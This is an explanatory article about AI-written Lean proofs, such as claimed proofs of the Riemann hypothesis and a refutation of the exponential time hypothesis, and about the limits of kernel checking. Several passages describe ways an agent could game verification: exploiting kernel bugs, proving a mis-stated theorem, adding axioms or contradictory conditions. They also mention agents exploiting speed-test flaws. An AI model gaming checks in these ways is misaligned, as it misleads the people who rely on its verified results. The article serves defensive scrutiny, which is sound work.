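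Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's tests.

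### When the kernel itself had a bug

Mathematicians had a recent reason to want several checkers. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

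*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. More worryingly, the disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura still considers independent checkers worthwhile, because the disproof had to exploit a different bug in each program, and the one in nanoda was already fixed in the up-to-date version.

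Con-leche addresses this problem with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Claude therefore helped write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. This matters less than it would if the checker were an AI judge, because con-leche follows fixed rules, and checkers that Claude didn't write also accepted the proof.

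Agents have often exploited flaws in speed tests, so they might also exploit flaws in Lean. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. But an agent that can't find a real proof has an obvious reason to try, and AI models have become very good at finding such bugs.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what the paper says. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that no smaller number except 1 divides. Suppose an agent leaves out "greater than 1":

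```
def MyPrime (n : Nat) := ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n
theorem one_is_prime : MyPrime 1 :=
  fun k h1 h2 _ => Nat.lt_irrefl 1 (Nat.lt_trans h1 h2)
```

Under the definition, n is prime if no number k between 1 and n divides it. No whole number lies between 1 and 1, so 1 meets the definition, and the proof is correct. Sonny tested a file with the same omission, and Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. Someone has to read the definition to notice that the theorem is not about primes.

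Many mistakes in a formal statement are caught because they make it false and therefore impossible to prove. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, no proof of that version could pass. The mistakes to worry about are those that make a statement easier to prove.

Reading the formal statement of a theorem can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to read because Mathlib already contained everything needed to state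 it.

The Lean code may also prove less than the paper claims. Of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader could easily assume it did, just as a reader might assume that a "Results Reproduced" badge covers every claim in a paper.

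Faulty statements also occur in collections that researchers rely on. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems for testing AI systems. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible defects and automatically confirmed 398 of them, including false statements and trivially true ones.

### Extra assumptions

An agent could also prove the right statement by assuming something it shouldn't. If a file declares `axiom bad : 2 + 2 = 5`, Lean accepts a theorem with the same statement. The `#print axioms` command exposes this by listing `bad`. For the Riemann hypothesis, it listed only Lean's three standard axioms. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, estimates that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

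That command doesn't list conditions written into the theorem itself. An agent could prove "if X, then the Riemann hypothesis" without proving X, or put contradictory conditions before a theorem so that anything follows from them.

A program called Comparator guards against both tricks. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file, and Comparator checks the agent's theorem against it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, a theorem that passes has the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and has a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. The person then has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, not the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

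A Lean proof may not follow the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They also show that no program can faithfully translate every ambiguous passage of mathematical prose into Lean. A person can still check one short Lean statement. If that statement is right, the theorem is proved, but the written argument could still contain a mistake, so anyone who wants to learn from it should check it separately.

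### A claim that no experiment could have tested

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is that there is a number c greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

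Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Apart from smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes at most 2^(K·n·log log n / √log n) steps, where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c > 0, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The algorithm doesn't speed up every hard problem. For example, it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

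OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Szeider read the formal statement and confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the weaker bound still expresses the intended result.

Szeider also calculated that the version of the algorithm with the paper's best bound offers no advantage over exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Running the program on real problems would therefore never show the speedup. The proof can establish the speedup because it covers every possible n, including values too large to test.

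### Why experiments have no kernel

In principle, Lean could prove that a particular program for method A, the image classifier from the first section, gives 9,410 of 10,000 stored images the same labels as a stored answer file. That would rule out an arithmetic mistake or an invented score for that program. But it wouldn't show that the answer file's labels are correct or that the images resemble those the classifier will be used on.

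To prove a claim about the outside world, an agent would have to add facts about the world as axioms, such as "these image labels are correct". Readers could see from the axiom list what the agent had assumed, but someone would still have to check the labels against the images. Turning the claim into a precise test, as ARATest does, doesn't remove the need for that check.

Some results in an ordinary machine-learning paper could still have a Lean proof. If an agent claims that its training method always converges under certain conditions, it could prove that in Lean and run an experiment to show that the method works well in practice. The proof wouldn't establish that real data meets those conditions.

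### A proof that is certified but hard to learn from

At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and five to six weeks to read the short version. The reader would mostly confirm that each step follows, which the checkers have already established.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, which ideas in the proof are new, and whether the same method could solve other problems. They can't learn any of this from the Lean kernel's acceptance of the proof. They can cite the theorem in other Lean proofs immediately, but they have to understand the argument before they can adapt it.

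Rubinstein has begun writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. Readers of that draft still had to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

Readers of the exponential time result got help sooner. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. About a month after the original, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simpler refutation.

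Agents can now write formal proofs much faster than people can explain them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One precaution would be to require a readable explanation with the Lean code. Reviewers would have to judge that explanation themselves, since Lean's kernel can't check whether it is clear or even whether it describes the proof it accompanies.
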